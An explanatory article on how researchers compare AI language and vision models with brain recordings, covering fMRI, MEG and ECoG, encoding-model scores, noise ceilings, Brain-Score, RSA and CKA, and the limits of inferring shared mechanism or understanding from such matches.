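# What similarity between brains and AI models does and does not show about AI cognition

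## What is compared when a model is compared with a brain

An artificial neural network, the kind of program behind current AI systems, turns a sentence or a picture into long lists of numbers before it produces an output. A brain turns the same sentence or picture into patterns of electrical activity. To compare the two, researchers in neuroscience and AI give a person and a model the same material, record what happens inside each, and measure how well one record predicts the other. The prediction is often better than chance. It is harder to tell whether this means that the model holds information similar to the brain's, works in a similar way, or even understands and feels.

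A small dataset shows the whole procedure. For *The “Podcast” ECoG dataset for modeling neural activity during natural language comprehension* (2025), Zada, Nastase and colleagues recorded brain activity in nine people with epilepsy as they listened to a 30-minute story from the podcast *This American Life*. The listeners already had electrodes in their heads for medical reasons. The researchers gave a transcript of the story, just over 5,000 words, to GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019 that is much smaller than current ones. For each word, they had the electrical activity at up to 1,330 electrodes and 1,600 numbers from inside the model. They used regression to predict the activity from the numbers.

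### What the recordings measure

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen. When neurons in part of the brain become more active, they use more oxygen, and the body sends them more oxygen-rich blood than they need. The scanner can detect this change because blood with oxygen and blood without it behave differently in a magnetic field.

The scanner divides the brain into small boxes, called voxels, and produces one number per voxel per image. Each number reflects the combined blood supply of all the neurons in the voxel. *fMRI Beyond the Clinic*, an early introduction to the method, compares a voxel to a grain of rice and says a typical brain contains about 150,000 voxels. That is still roughly the scale. Many of the scans that Wolna, Wright and colleagues (2026) analysed in *The Extended Language Network* have voxels two millimetres on a side, with a new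 image every two seconds.

The blood response is also delayed, peaking about six to eight seconds after the neurons fire, so an image mostly reflects words that the person heard several seconds earlier. A two-second image spans ten or more syllables, since speech runs at five or more syllables a second, according to *Converging Evidence From Electrocorticography and BOLD fMRI for a Sharp Functional Boundary*.

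Magnetoencephalography (MEG) is much faster. Sensors around the head detect the weak magnetic fields that arise when many neurons carry current together, and track them millisecond by millisecond. The source of the signal is hard to locate, because different arrangements of sources inside the head can produce the same field outside it. MEG also picks up activity in the folds of the cortex far better than activity on the crests between them, and little from deep structures.

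In electrocorticography (ECoG), surgeons place electrodes under the skull, directly on the surface of the brain, which gives fine detail in both space and time. Only patients who need the surgery can take part, and doctors choose the positions for clinical reasons, so coverage is patchy and differs from person to person. In the Podcast recordings, most contacts were about two millimetres across and sat five or ten millimetres apart, and some electrodes went deeper into the brain. Zada and colleagues used the strength of the fast part of the signal, between 70 and 200 cycles a second, as their index of local activity.

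Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistics and human brain*, give these rough figures for the three methods:

| Method | What it picks up | Detail in space | Detail in time | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI | Changes in blood oxygen | Millimetres | Seconds | Too slow to follow single words |
| MEG | Magnetic fields outside the head | Under a centimetre at best | Milliseconds | Uncertain location |
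| ECoG | Electrical activity at the brain's surface | Millimetres | Under a millisecond | Needs surgery; patients only |

The recording method limits which questions researchers can ask. With fMRI, they can ask in which brain areas a model predicts activity. To ask which part of a model matches brain activity at a given moment after a word, they need MEG or electrodes.

### What goes on inside a language model

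A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers train such a model. The model receives a stretch of text from a huge collection, mostly taken from the web, and predicts the next token. The training program compares the prediction with the actual next token and uses the error to adjust the model's parameters, the numerical settings that determine its output. It repeats this many times. Developers usually then train the model further, for instance on human ratings of its answers, but next-word prediction comes first and produces most of what brain studies have examined.

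The model first turns each token into a list of numbers, and each layer then computes a new list from the previous one. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all well-known language models, a mechanism called attention lets each layer combine a token's numbers with those of other tokens in the text. A layer's activations are the numbers its units take for a given input. They depend on context, so "bank" gets different activations after "river" than after "savings". Older methods gave each word the same list in every sentence. Lopopolo, Fedorenko and colleagues (2024) explain both approaches in *Cognitive Computational Neuroscience of Language*.

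Nobody decides what the activations in the middle of the model should represent; they are whatever turned out to help it predict well during training. Next-word training also uses no brain data, which is why a match with the brain surprised people and needs explaining.

### The same text for a person and a model

To align the two records, researchers need to know when each word occurred. Zada and colleagues transcribed the story by hand and time-stamped each word. For every word, they took the brain signal from two seconds before its onset to two seconds after, and tested the model's activations against the signal at each moment in that window separately.

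They tested simpler descriptions of the story in the same way: the sound spectrum, the speech sounds in each word, grammatical labels, and older, fixed word lists. GPT-2 XL's activations gave the best predictions at most electrodes. In the early auditory cortex, where the brain first processes sound, the sound spectrum gave better predictions around and after the start of each word. This makes sense, since GPT-2 XL received only the transcript, not the audio.

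Saying that the brain and the model receive "the same text" therefore overstates how alike their inputs are. A listener hears the speaker's tone and pace and remembers how the story began, while the model gets only the written words, often in a short passage. In *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025) used MEG recordings of three people who listened to ten hours of audiobooks, and gave the text to 22 language models. Each model saw 50 words at a time, except when the researchers were testing the effect of context itself. They also ran the regression in the opposite direction, predicting the model's activations from the brain signal. Researchers use both directions and describe either result as a match between model and brain.

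### Finding the language network

Only a small part of the brain specialises in language. Wolna and colleagues searched the whole brain for areas that do and found many beyond the well-known ones, but together these areas made up less than five per cent of the grey matter. Many comparisons with language models therefore use only the language network, a set of connected areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left. These areas respond when people listen, read, speak or write, and respond much less during other kinds of thought.

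The language network sits in slightly different places in different people. *Probabilistic atlas for the language network based on precision fMRI data* uses scans of 806 people to show that the same point on a standard brain map can belong to the language network in one person and to a neighbouring network in another. Wolna and colleagues marked the fifth of each person's brain that responded most strongly to language, then overlaid the maps of 706 people. No voxel was marked in more than about 78 per cent of them.

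For this reason, researchers locate the network in each person separately, using a task called a localizer. In the scanner, a participant reads twelve-word sentences and lists of twelve made-up words, one item every 450 milliseconds. *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions* gives as examples the sentence "Nobody could have predicted the earthquake in this part of the country" and a list that begins "U bizby acworrily midaral". Both require looking at letters and working out how they sound, but only the sentence has familiar words joined by grammar. Subtracting the response to the lists from the response to the sentences removes most of what they share, and researchers take the voxels with the largest remaining response as that person's language voxels. The task takes about twelve minutes. Listening versions, which compare clear speech with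 speech too distorted to understand, identify almost the same core areas.

Researchers then test a model against those voxels. For example, *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* selected its brain data this way.

### What "representation" and "alignment" mean

Papers in this field often report that models and brains have similar representations. Raugel and colleagues define a representation as "linearly readable information", meaning that recorded signals represent a fact about the input if a weighted sum of them is enough to recover it. This research sense is weaker than the ordinary one, in which a representation is something a mind has and uses, like a mental picture of a route.

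*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what people in different fields mean by "representation". On the most permissive view, any internal state that carries information about something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. A stricter view also requires the information to be in a format that the rest of the system could use. The signals leaving the eye contain enough information to identify the object in front of it, but a simple readout cannot extract the answer until later brain areas have reworked them. The strictest view requires that the system actually use the information, so that it affects what happens next. A regression between activations and voxels finds information in a simple format, but it does not show that the system uses that information. To show that, researchers would have to change the activity and see whether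 behaviour changes. In what follows, a representation is a pattern of activity, in a brain or a model, that carries information about an input.

"Alignment" is more confusing because it has two established, largely unrelated meanings. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) uses it for the extent to which the internal representations of two systems agree, and lists half a dozen other names for the same idea. In AI safety, alignment refers to whether a system acts to achieve the goals its developers or users intend. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes several versions of that aim, such as following a person's expressed intentions and acting on human values, and argues that following expressed intentions may not be enough.

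A model that is "aligned with the brain" in the neuroscientists' sense could still ignore its instructions. Researchers have to test whether agreement in representations helps a system learn human values, and *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023) does so, treating the two as separate quantities. Here, "brain match" means what many papers call brain alignment, and "AI alignment" means alignment in the safety sense.

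### Four claims of increasing strength

Discussions of brain matches tend to slide between claims that need different evidence. From weakest to strongest:

1. The model's activity predicts the brain's activity.
2. The model and the brain carry the same information about the input.
3. They compute that information in the same way, by the same steps.
4. The model understands, wants or feels as people do.

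Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, compare a clockwork clock with a digital one, and their example covers all four if we add a thermometer on a sunny windowsill. The thermometer's reading rises through the morning, so for a few hours it predicts the clocks' readings rather well. But it carries information about temperature, and a cloudy day would expose the difference. The two clocks do carry the same information, but one contains cogs and the other a microchip, which you could only discover by opening the cases. Even if both contained identical clockwork, that would be no reason to think that either clock understands what time is or cares whether it is accurate.

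A model's activations can predict a brain recording because they track when words occur or how common the words are, or because both the activations and the recording drift slowly over time. In *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, Jia (2026) put 414 such predictions through unusually strict checks. The model's activations improved on a simple baseline in 196 of them, but none of the 414 passed the full test, which also required the activations to beat controls such as random numbers and the model's own activations shifted in time. Jia used one collection of already processed recordings and does not claim that the result holds for every comparison, but it shows that predicting a brain recording can be weak evidence that a model shares information with the brain. Jain, Vo and colleagues (2024) write in *Computational Language Modeling and the Promise of In Silico Experimentation* that these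 models predict brain responses extremely well, and that researchers are unsure why.

Raugel and colleagues compared the order of events in brains and models. Early layers matched the brain best soon after a word began, and deeper layers matched it later, with a correlation of 0.99 between depth and timing when averaged over nine models. They conclude that brains and models follow a similar computational path. The order is evidence about process that a prediction score alone would not have provided. But it doesn't show that brains and models take the same steps, because two systems could both move from single words to meaning in context using different operations. Zhang and colleagues ask for behavioural, causal and biological evidence, as well as evidence about timing, before anyone claims a shared mechanism.

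Even proof that a brain and a model share a mechanism would not by itself show that the model understands, wants or feels. Someone would also have to say what understanding, wanting and feeling depend on, and then show that the shared mechanism is the part that matters. Mahowald and colleagues describe an older version of the same unsupported inference, in which people assume that a system that is good at language must be good at thinking because the two usually occur together in other people.

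## How neural predictivity scores are computed, and what they leave open

Most brain scores come from an encoding model, a standard regression that predicts recorded brain activity from an AI model's activations for the same stimuli. The score depends on several choices made in computing it, and a score of "50 per cent" is easy to misread without knowing those choices.

### From sentences to a raw score

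Many language studies use Pereira2018, an fMRI dataset named after its first author and year. Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues used it in *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*, and their procedure is fairly typical. Ten people each read up to 627 sentences in a scanner. They read each sentence three times, and it stayed on the screen for four seconds each time. The researchers averaged the three responses to get one number per sentence for each voxel in that person's language network.

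Kauf and colleagues then gave the sentences to GPT-2 XL and saved the activations at each of its 48 layers. A layer produces 1,600 numbers for every token, but a voxel has only one number for the whole sentence, so researchers have to reduce each layer's output to one set of 1,600 numbers per sentence. Kauf and colleagues used the activations at the last token, the full stop, because attention lets that token draw on everything before it. The common alternative is to average over all the tokens.

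The next step is to fit a regression for each voxel. It finds 1,600 weights, one per unit, that bring the weighted sum of the activations as close as possible to the voxel's response. But there are too few sentences to determine the weights. The larger of the two experiments in the dataset has 384 sentences, and setting aside a fifth of them for testing leaves about 307. With more weights than sentences, infinitely many sets of weights can fit the training data perfectly, and most of them predict new sentences badly.

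Ridge regression is the usual remedy. It chooses the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\sum_i (y_i - x_i \cdot w)^2 + \lambda \sum_j w_j^2$$

Here $y_i$ is the voxel's response to sentence $i$, and $x_i$ is the list of activations for that sentence. The first sum is the prediction error. The second is a penalty on large weights, and $\lambda$ sets how heavy it is. The solution is

$$w = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

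where $X$ stacks the activations for all the training sentences and $I$ is the identity matrix. With $\lambda$ at zero, the penalty disappears and leaves ordinary least squares, which is what Kauf and colleagues used. As $\lambda$ grows, the weights shrink towards zero and the predictions become more cautious. Researchers usually try several values on part of the training data and keep the one that predicts best.

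The penalty shrinks some weights more than others. Along each of the model's main axes of variation, which are fixed combinations of units, ridge multiplies the least-squares weight by $s/(s+\lambda)$, where $s$ is the sum of squares of the activations along that axis. With $\lambda = 10$, an axis with $s = 90$ keeps 90 per cent of its weight, and one with $s = 1$ keeps 9 per cent. Ridge therefore favours whatever the model represents strongly, which may not be what matters most to its computation. *Representation Biases* describes how networks represent some features more strongly than others because those features are simpler or more common in the training data, and warns that this could bias comparisons with brains.

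To test the encoding model, researchers apply the weights to the held-out sentences and correlate the predicted responses with the measured ones. Kauf and colleagues did this five times, holding out a different fifth of the sentences each time. They averaged the five correlations for each voxel and took the median over each person's voxels. They repeated this for every layer and reported the best layer's score. The choice of held-out sentences matters a great deal because shuffled splits can inflate the score.

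Picking the best of 48 layers gives the model a slight advantage, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck. Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues compared 43 language models this way in *The neural architecture of language* (2021), and Kauf and colleagues followed their method. To check for this advantage, Schrimpf's team chose the layer using one part of the data and scored it on another.

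### Dividing by the noise ceiling

Raw correlations in fMRI are low, in large part because the recordings are noisy. The same person reading the same sentence twice produces two different recordings, and no model of the sentence could predict the difference. Researchers therefore divide the raw score by a noise ceiling, an estimate of the best score any model could reach.

When the same person gets the same stimulus repeatedly, the ceiling has a simple form. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, write it for long recordings as

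$$\sqrt{\frac{S}{S + N/n}}$$

where $S$ is the variance of the repeatable response, $N$ is the variance of the noise, and $n$ is the number of presentations averaged together. If the noise has nine times the variance of the signal, the ceiling is 0.32 for a single presentation and 0.83 for the average of twenty. The ceiling is therefore a fact about the experiment as much as about the brain.

Language researchers often estimate the ceiling from other people's brain responses. They pick one participant as the target, fit a regression that predicts each of that person's voxels from the other participants' voxels, and test it on held-out sentences, as they would a model. They repeat this with different numbers of other participants, fit a curve to the results, and extend the curve to an infinitely large group. For Pereira2018, Kauf and colleagues did this with the five people who had taken part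 in both experiments and got a ceiling of 0.32.

Suppose a model gets a raw score of 0.16 on this dataset. This score is a correlation, and squaring it gives the share of variance the model accounts for, which is 2.6 per cent of the variance in the recorded signal. The normalised score is 0.16 divided by 0.32, or 50 per cent, but this doesn't mean the model accounts for half of what the language network does. Even a perfect normalised score would mean a correlation of 0.32, or about 10 per cent of the variance. The rest is noise, activity unrelated to the sentence, or a response to the sentence that isn't predicted by other people's brain activity.

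The same arithmetic applies to the variance that counts as explainable under the ceiling. A model whose correlation is half the ceiling explains a quarter of that variance. Schrimpf and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL scored close to 100 per cent of the ceiling on Pereira2018 and on an ECoG dataset with a ceiling of 0.17, and described this as nearly all of the "explainable variance". Squaring makes little difference to scores that high, but it matters for lower ones. On their third dataset, in which people listened to stories, GPT-2 XL reached 32 per cent of the ceiling, which is about a tenth of the explainable variance.

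The ceiling is also uncertain. Maier and colleagues analysed the other-brains method and concluded that its estimates tend to be too low. The other people's recordings are noisy too, their brains may not contain every response that the target's brain makes, and the regression makes errors because the recording is short. Researchers also assume that predictions level off quickly when they extend the curve to an infinite group. In simulated data with a known ceiling, the method levelled off far below it. Maier and colleagues suggest that this may be why models so often score above 100 per cent, which would be impossible with a true ceiling. Their recordings came from people looking at pictures or watching television, so we can only guess how far off the language ceilings are.

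They advise reporting a range, from the raw score to the normalised one. In the example above, the model achieved between 16 and 50 per cent of the best possible correlation. A score of 100 per cent on Pereira2018 means that the model predicts a person's responses about as well as an infinitely large group of other people's brains would, according to an estimate extrapolated from five people. Some aspects of the person's responses may still be unexplained.

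A more mundane mistake also inflates scores. When stimuli are presented repeatedly, researchers often split the repeats into two halves, correlate them, and correct for the smaller amount of data in each half. The corrected figure is the maximum share of variance a model can explain, so the ceiling for a correlation is its square root. According to Maier and colleagues, people often forget to take the root. If the corrected figure is 0.64, the ceiling is 0.80, and a raw correlation of 0.40 is 50 per cent of it. Without the root, the same model's score is 62.5 per cent.

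Still, some normalisation is better than none. Without it, a good model tested on noisy recordings can score lower than a poor model tested on clean ones, so scores from different datasets are not comparable.

### Brain-Score and its narrow margins

Brain-Score is a platform that runs the same tests on many models and ranks them on a public leaderboard. It started in 2018 with vision and now also covers language. One of its best-known tests uses recordings of how 168 sites in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques responded to 3,200 images of objects. This region is a late stage of visual processing that supports object recognition.

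*Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula. The platform uses partial least squares instead of ridge regression, first compressing the activations into 25 directions chosen because they vary together with the brain responses. It fits the regression on nine tenths of the images and tests it on the rest, repeating this ten times. The score is the median correlation across recording sites, averaged over the ten rounds and divided by a ceiling of 0.82. These data are much less noisy than fMRI because they are recorded with electrodes and averaged over repeated presentations. For example, *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2* (2023) describes averaging each neuron's response over 20 presentations of the same image for the platform's early visual areas.

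The gaps between models' scores on a leaderboard are too small to show that the top model has the most brain-like design. In *System identification of neural systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) compared markedly different architectures on Brain-Score data and found that the scores had a standard deviation below 0.03.

Huang and colleagues then tested how much a single network's score can change while its outputs stay almost the same. They took the leaderboard's top vision model for neural data and made small changes to its parameters, chosen to raise or lower its match with the monkey recordings. Its score ranged from 0.618 to 0.719, and it still gave the same top answer on at least 94 per cent of the images. The scores of seven different architectures on the same test spanned only about 0.075. The search was deliberate, so ordinary training might never reach such extremes, and it partly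 used the test's own images and recording sites. On images and sites it had not used, the range shrank to 0.039. That is still about half the gap between the best and worst of the seven architectures, so a lead of a few hundredths is weak evidence of which design is closer to the brain.

### What a fitted readout can ignore

The weighted sum that turns activations into a prediction is called a linear readout, and its flexibility is the main reason to be careful about what a high score means. Suppose ten directions in a model's activations track things the brain also responds to, such as the topic of a sentence, and everything else in the model is unlike anything in a brain. The regression can give those ten directions large weights and everything else weights near zero, so the model would score about as well as one that contained only the ten. A high score shows that the brain's responses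 can be predicted from the model, but it doesn't show how much of the model has a counterpart in the brain.

Something like this seems to happen in vision. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) reduced each of many networks to the fewer than ten dimensions it shared most with other networks, and its similarity to human fMRI recordings changed little. They take this as a sign that brains and networks share a core set of representations. The result also means that most of what distinguishes one network from another made little difference to the match.

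Researchers still have good reasons to fit a readout. No unit in a language model corresponds to a particular voxel, so they need some way to map one to the other. Predicting one person's brain activity from other people's also requires a mapping, as the other-brains ceiling shows. A linear readout can only reweight and add up what the model already makes available. If the brain responds to a combination of two features, and the model represents each of them separately, a weighted sum cannot compute the combination. Testing on held-out data also rules out a match that comes purely from memorising the training data.

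Schrimpf and colleagues had further evidence that the regression alone did not produce their scores. Models that did well on one experiment in Pereira2018 also did well on the other, with a correlation of 0.94 across models. The correlations with the ECoG and story datasets were weaker, at 0.50 and 0.63. The high scores also held up under representational similarity analysis (RSA), which can compare two systems without fitting any weights.

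### Effective dimensionality

If a readout can pick out useful directions, then a model that offers more directions has a better chance of containing the right ones. Effective dimensionality measures roughly how many a model offers. Researchers find the model's principal components, the independent directions along which its activations vary most, and measure the variance $v_i$ along each. Effective dimensionality is then

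$$\frac{\left(\sum_i v_i\right)^2}{\sum_i v_i^2}$$

Three units that vary equally and independently have an effective dimensionality of 3. If nearly all the variation in the three units instead lies along one line, with variances of 98, 1 and 1, the effective dimensionality is about 1.04.

In *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, Elmoznino and Bonner (2024) measured the effective dimensionality of 568 layers of vision networks, using 10,000 photographs. They then used each layer to predict human fMRI responses and the same kind of macaque recordings as in the Brain-Score test. Layers with higher effective dimensionality predicted held-out brain responses better. This held for trained and untrained networks, and when they compared only layers at the same position in the network. The relationship was weaker in earlier visual areas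 and absent in the monkeys' primary visual cortex.

In one simulation, researchers drew a brain's dimensions and a model's dimensions from the same large pool of possible ways to describe images. When models differed widely in how many dimensions they had, the bigger ones predicted the brain better because they were more likely to include whatever the experiment happened to measure. The researchers say this would be true even if the brain's code were low-dimensional. A high score could therefore reflect how many dimensions a model has rather than any special resemblance to the brain.

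Elmoznino and Bonner found the same pattern using RSA with no fitted weights, so it is not just an artefact of regression. The high-dimensional networks were also better at learning new object categories from 50 examples each, something brains do well. Human visual cortex may use many dimensions too. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports that meaningful variation extends far beyond the few strongest directions, and that people share even the weaker ones. If so, that would explain why high-dimensional models score well. It may also explain why fewer than ten dimensions were enough for Chen and Bonner, if their similarity measure mostly reflected the strongest directions in the recordings.

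The size of the effect depends on which networks are compared. An earlier study by Conwell and colleagues found no link between effective dimensionality and scores across a very mixed set of trained networks. Elmoznino and Bonner reply that architecture affects effective dimensionality for reasons unrelated to learning, so the same value can mean different things in different designs. They also point out that Conwell and colleagues calculated the measure differently. Having more units does not seem to raise scores much. In *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019), the number of features in a layer was unrelated to its score for the inferior temporal cortex and only modestly related to its score for an earlier area.

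### Does the best-fitting model turn out to be the right one?

One way to test the method is to use it where the answer is known. Suppose one of twenty models correctly described how people judge images. The test is whether fitting all twenty and picking the best predictor would identify that model.

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, ran this experiment with people's judgments instead of brain recordings. In the original task, a person looks at three pictures and picks the odd one out. For each of twenty vision networks, Avitan and Golan fitted a linear transformation of the network's activations to 4.5 million of these judgments. They also tuned each network so that its simulated answers were as variable as those of real people, who pick the most common answer only about 68 per cent of the time.

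Then they used each network in turn to generate artificial answers in place of the human's, and fitted all twenty networks to those answers from scratch, including the one that had generated them. If the method works, that network should predict the held-out answers best. Picking a network at random would identify the right one 5 per cent of the time.

With a few thousand judgments, the method found the right network less than 20 per cent of the time. With 100,000, which is typical of smaller experiments, it was still right less than 50 per cent of the time, and even with 4.2 million it stayed below 80 per cent. The errors were systematic. The method kept attributing data produced by other networks to a version of CLIP, OpenAI's image-and-text model. Giving every network the same number of features did not help.

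A network was harder to identify when the fitting had changed its representations a lot, or when they had a high effective dimensionality afterwards. Both suggest that the readout is responsible. When Avitan and Golan allowed less flexible transformations, the right network scored highest more often, but all the networks predicted real human judgments less well. More flexible fitting therefore raises scores but makes models harder to tell apart.

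The 80 per cent figure can't be carried over to brain studies. A brain recording is a long list of continuous measurements, whereas an odd-one-out judgment is a single choice, and Avitan and Golan say their results can't show how bad the problem is for neural data. Han, Poggio and Cheung had run a similar test using activations from artificial networks in place of brain recordings. Linear regression identified most of the networks correctly, but the data were noiseless. Both studies also included the true model among the candidates, an advantage neuroscientists don't have. When the real system is a brain, every candidate is wrong, and the best-fitting one is only the best predictor among them. Avitan and Golan suggest testing models on stimuli chosen to make their predictions differ, which should help more than collecting more of the same data.

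### The grid-cell case

A failure in navigation research shows what can go wrong when prediction is the only test. A rat can wander in search of food and then head home in a nearly straight line, even without landmarks. To do this, it has to track its speed and direction and add up its movements to work out its position, which researchers call path integration. The entorhinal cortex, a brain region that may do this, contains grid cells. Each one fires when the rat is at any of a set of points that form a triangular grid across the floor.

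Because grid cells fire in such a distinctive pattern, researchers can test the predictions of a proposed mechanism as well as compute a score. *Accurate path integration in continuous attractor network models of grid cells* (2008), for example, describes a network that takes in speed and heading, tracks position accurately, and produces grid-like firing, and it proposes experiments to test whether the rat's brain works that way.

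In *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain*, Schaeffer and colleagues use this circuit as their opening example against brain scores. The models that best predicted its activity did not match key properties that neuroscientists already knew it had. This can happen because a regression can approximate a triangular grid with a weighted sum of many units that respond to position in other ways, even if no single unit in the model fires in a grid.

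Schaeffer and colleagues call this an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people start optimising for it. They argue that by selecting for high scores, the field has mostly been rediscovering the properties of linear regression. That seems too strong a claim about brain scores in general. In *Brain-Like Object Recognition*, networks that predicted the inferior temporal cortex better also tended to make object judgments more like those of primates, with a correlation of 0.87. If the score measured only the quirks of regression, there would be no obvious reason for it to track behaviour. The workshop version of the argument, *Does Maximizing Neural Regression Scores Teach Us About The Brain?*, is milder and calls for a more pluralistic approach. The grid-cell case supports this milder position, since the known properties of the circuit revealed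 a mismatch that the scores had missed.

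## Representational similarity analysis and why similarity measures disagree

Brain scores depend on a fitted regression, whose flexibility makes models hard to tell apart. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini introduced in 2008, needs no fitting. It compares two systems by checking whether pairs of stimuli that evoke similar responses in one also evoke similar responses in the other.

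### RSA with four objects

Researchers present the same stimuli to both systems and record the pattern of activity that each stimulus produces. Within each system, they calculate how different the patterns are for every pair of stimuli. A common measure is one minus the correlation between the two patterns, which is 0 when they rise and fall together perfectly and 1 when they are unrelated. The results form a dissimilarity matrix, a table with the stimuli along both sides, which covers 4,186 pairs for 92 stimuli. Researchers then rank the pairs in each system from most alike to most different and correlate the two rankings.

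The rows and columns of both matrices stand for the same stimuli, so researchers don't have to match each unit in a model to a voxel, and can compare a person's fMRI scan with single-cell recordings from a monkey or with a computer program.

Suppose one system responds only to shape and another only to texture. We show them two smooth balls (objects 1 and 2) and two furry cubes (objects 3 and 4). For a second set, we swap the coverings of objects 2 and 3, which gives us a smooth ball, a furry ball, a smooth cube and a furry cube. The dissimilarities are:

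| Pair | Shape system, both sets | Texture system, first set | Texture system, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With the first set, the two systems match perfectly and the correlation is 1. With the second set it is −0.5, although neither system has changed. (It is negative because any two objects with the same shape now have different textures.)

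### Mimic and modulation effects

In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) call the perfect match a mimic effect, in which two systems that respond to different features get similar matrices because those features vary together in the stimuli. They call the drop from 1 to −0.5 a modulation effect, in which the score for the same two systems depends on which stimuli the researchers chose.

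They produced both effects in image-recognition networks. They trained one network on ordinary pictures from ten categories. For other copies, they added one pixel to each picture, and its position indicated the category. These copies classified pictures perfectly with the pixel and barely better than chance without it, so they had learned to rely on little else. For one copy, the researchers placed the pixels close together for categories that the ordinary network treated as alike. When the pictures included the pixel, this copy's RSA score with the ordinary network was about as high as the score between two ordinary networks. The score was much lower when the pictures had no pixel, and for copies trained with other pixel arrangements.

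A network that relied on a small white patch also matched recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques as well as a normally trained network did, even though the monkeys had seen the pictures without the patch.

The researchers had arranged the patches to fit the monkeys' data, and a natural confound might not line up so neatly. For the last experiment, they therefore ignored the brain data and placed the pixels by category, with animate things near one another, faces nearer to other faces than to bodies, and so on. The network that relied on these pixels matched human recordings as well as one trained on ordinary pictures, and random placement lowered the score. Many features in real photographs follow the same categories. A dog resembles a cat more than a ship in shape, colour and texture, so a system that used any one of these could get a similar matrix. Dujmović and colleagues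 have shown that such confounds could easily explain published results, but not that they do.

Some usual safeguards don't help much here. Testing on held-out pictures won't expose a confound that runs through the whole dataset. Balancing the stimuli, or statistically removing a feature's influence, works only for features that someone has thought of, and photographs have too many to list. Regression has the same weakness as RSA, since with the first set of objects it would predict the texture system's activity perfectly from the shape system's.

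Separating the features, as the second set does, helps. Dujmović and colleagues recommend controlled experiments that vary one feature at a time, a wider range of stimuli, and stimuli for which the candidate models' predictions differ. They also see less risk in comparing a brain's matrix with matrices built from explicit hypotheses, such as one based only on brightness. Researchers can then check in advance whether two hypotheses predict the same matrix.

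### CKA, and what each measure ignores

Machine-learning researchers usually compare networks with linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let $X$ hold one system's activations, with a row for each stimulus and a column for each unit, and let $Y$ hold the other's. After subtracting each unit's average from its column,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

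The matrix $X^\top Y$ has one entry for each pair of units, one from each system, measuring how strongly the two vary together across the stimuli. The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The denominator keeps the result between 0 and 1.

The neuroscientist Alex Williams points out in The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* that CKA and RSA are equivalent once RSA includes a centring step. In the four-object example, CKA is 1 for the first set and 0 for the second. The −0.5 from RSA was therefore a side effect of not centring, and the two systems are unrelated.

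The remaining measures are easier to picture if we treat each system's responses as a cloud of points, one per stimulus. For the Procrustes distance, researchers rotate and reflect one cloud until it lies as close as possible to the other, and measure the distance that remains. In linear regression, they may also stretch the cloud, squash it, or drop some of its dimensions. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, set out what each measure allows, and from this we can list the differences it ignores:

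| Measure | Differences it ignores |
|---|---|
| RSA | Which units carry the pattern; with rank correlation, everything about the dissimilarities except their order |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, reflection, position and overall size of the cloud |
| Procrustes distance | Rotation, reflection and position; also size, if researchers equalise it first |
| Linear regression | All of these, plus stretching, and any activity in the model that isn't needed for the prediction |

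This can make a large difference. Suppose two systems are shown the second set of objects, and each has one unit for shape and one for texture. In the first system the shape unit responds three times as strongly as the texture unit, and in the second the reverse is true. Regression predicts either system perfectly from the other, but their CKA is only 0.22. Both results are correct, because the systems contain the same information but differ in how strongly they represent shape and texture. That difference matters if whatever receives the signals responds more to strong ones.

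### What a match implies about decodable information

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, give CKA a more concrete meaning. A decoder is a weighted sum of a system's activity that estimates some property of the stimulus. Choose a target $z$, with one number per stimulus, and find the best decoder for it in each system. With a suitable penalty on large weights, the estimates are proportional to $XX^\top z$ and $YY^\top z$. To measure how well they agree, multiply them together stimulus by stimulus and add up the results. Averaged over random targets, the agreement is proportional to

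$$\mathrm{Tr}(XX^\top YY^\top)=\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2$$

which is the numerator of CKA. A high CKA therefore means that decoders reading the same target from the two systems will, on average, give similar answers.

However, the average is over arbitrary targets, in which each stimulus's number is unrelated to the others. It gives no extra weight to properties that matter to an animal, such as whether something is edible, so two systems could have a high CKA and still differ on one of those properties. Harvey and colleagues suggest that researchers with a particular hypothesis compare decoders for a specific target instead.

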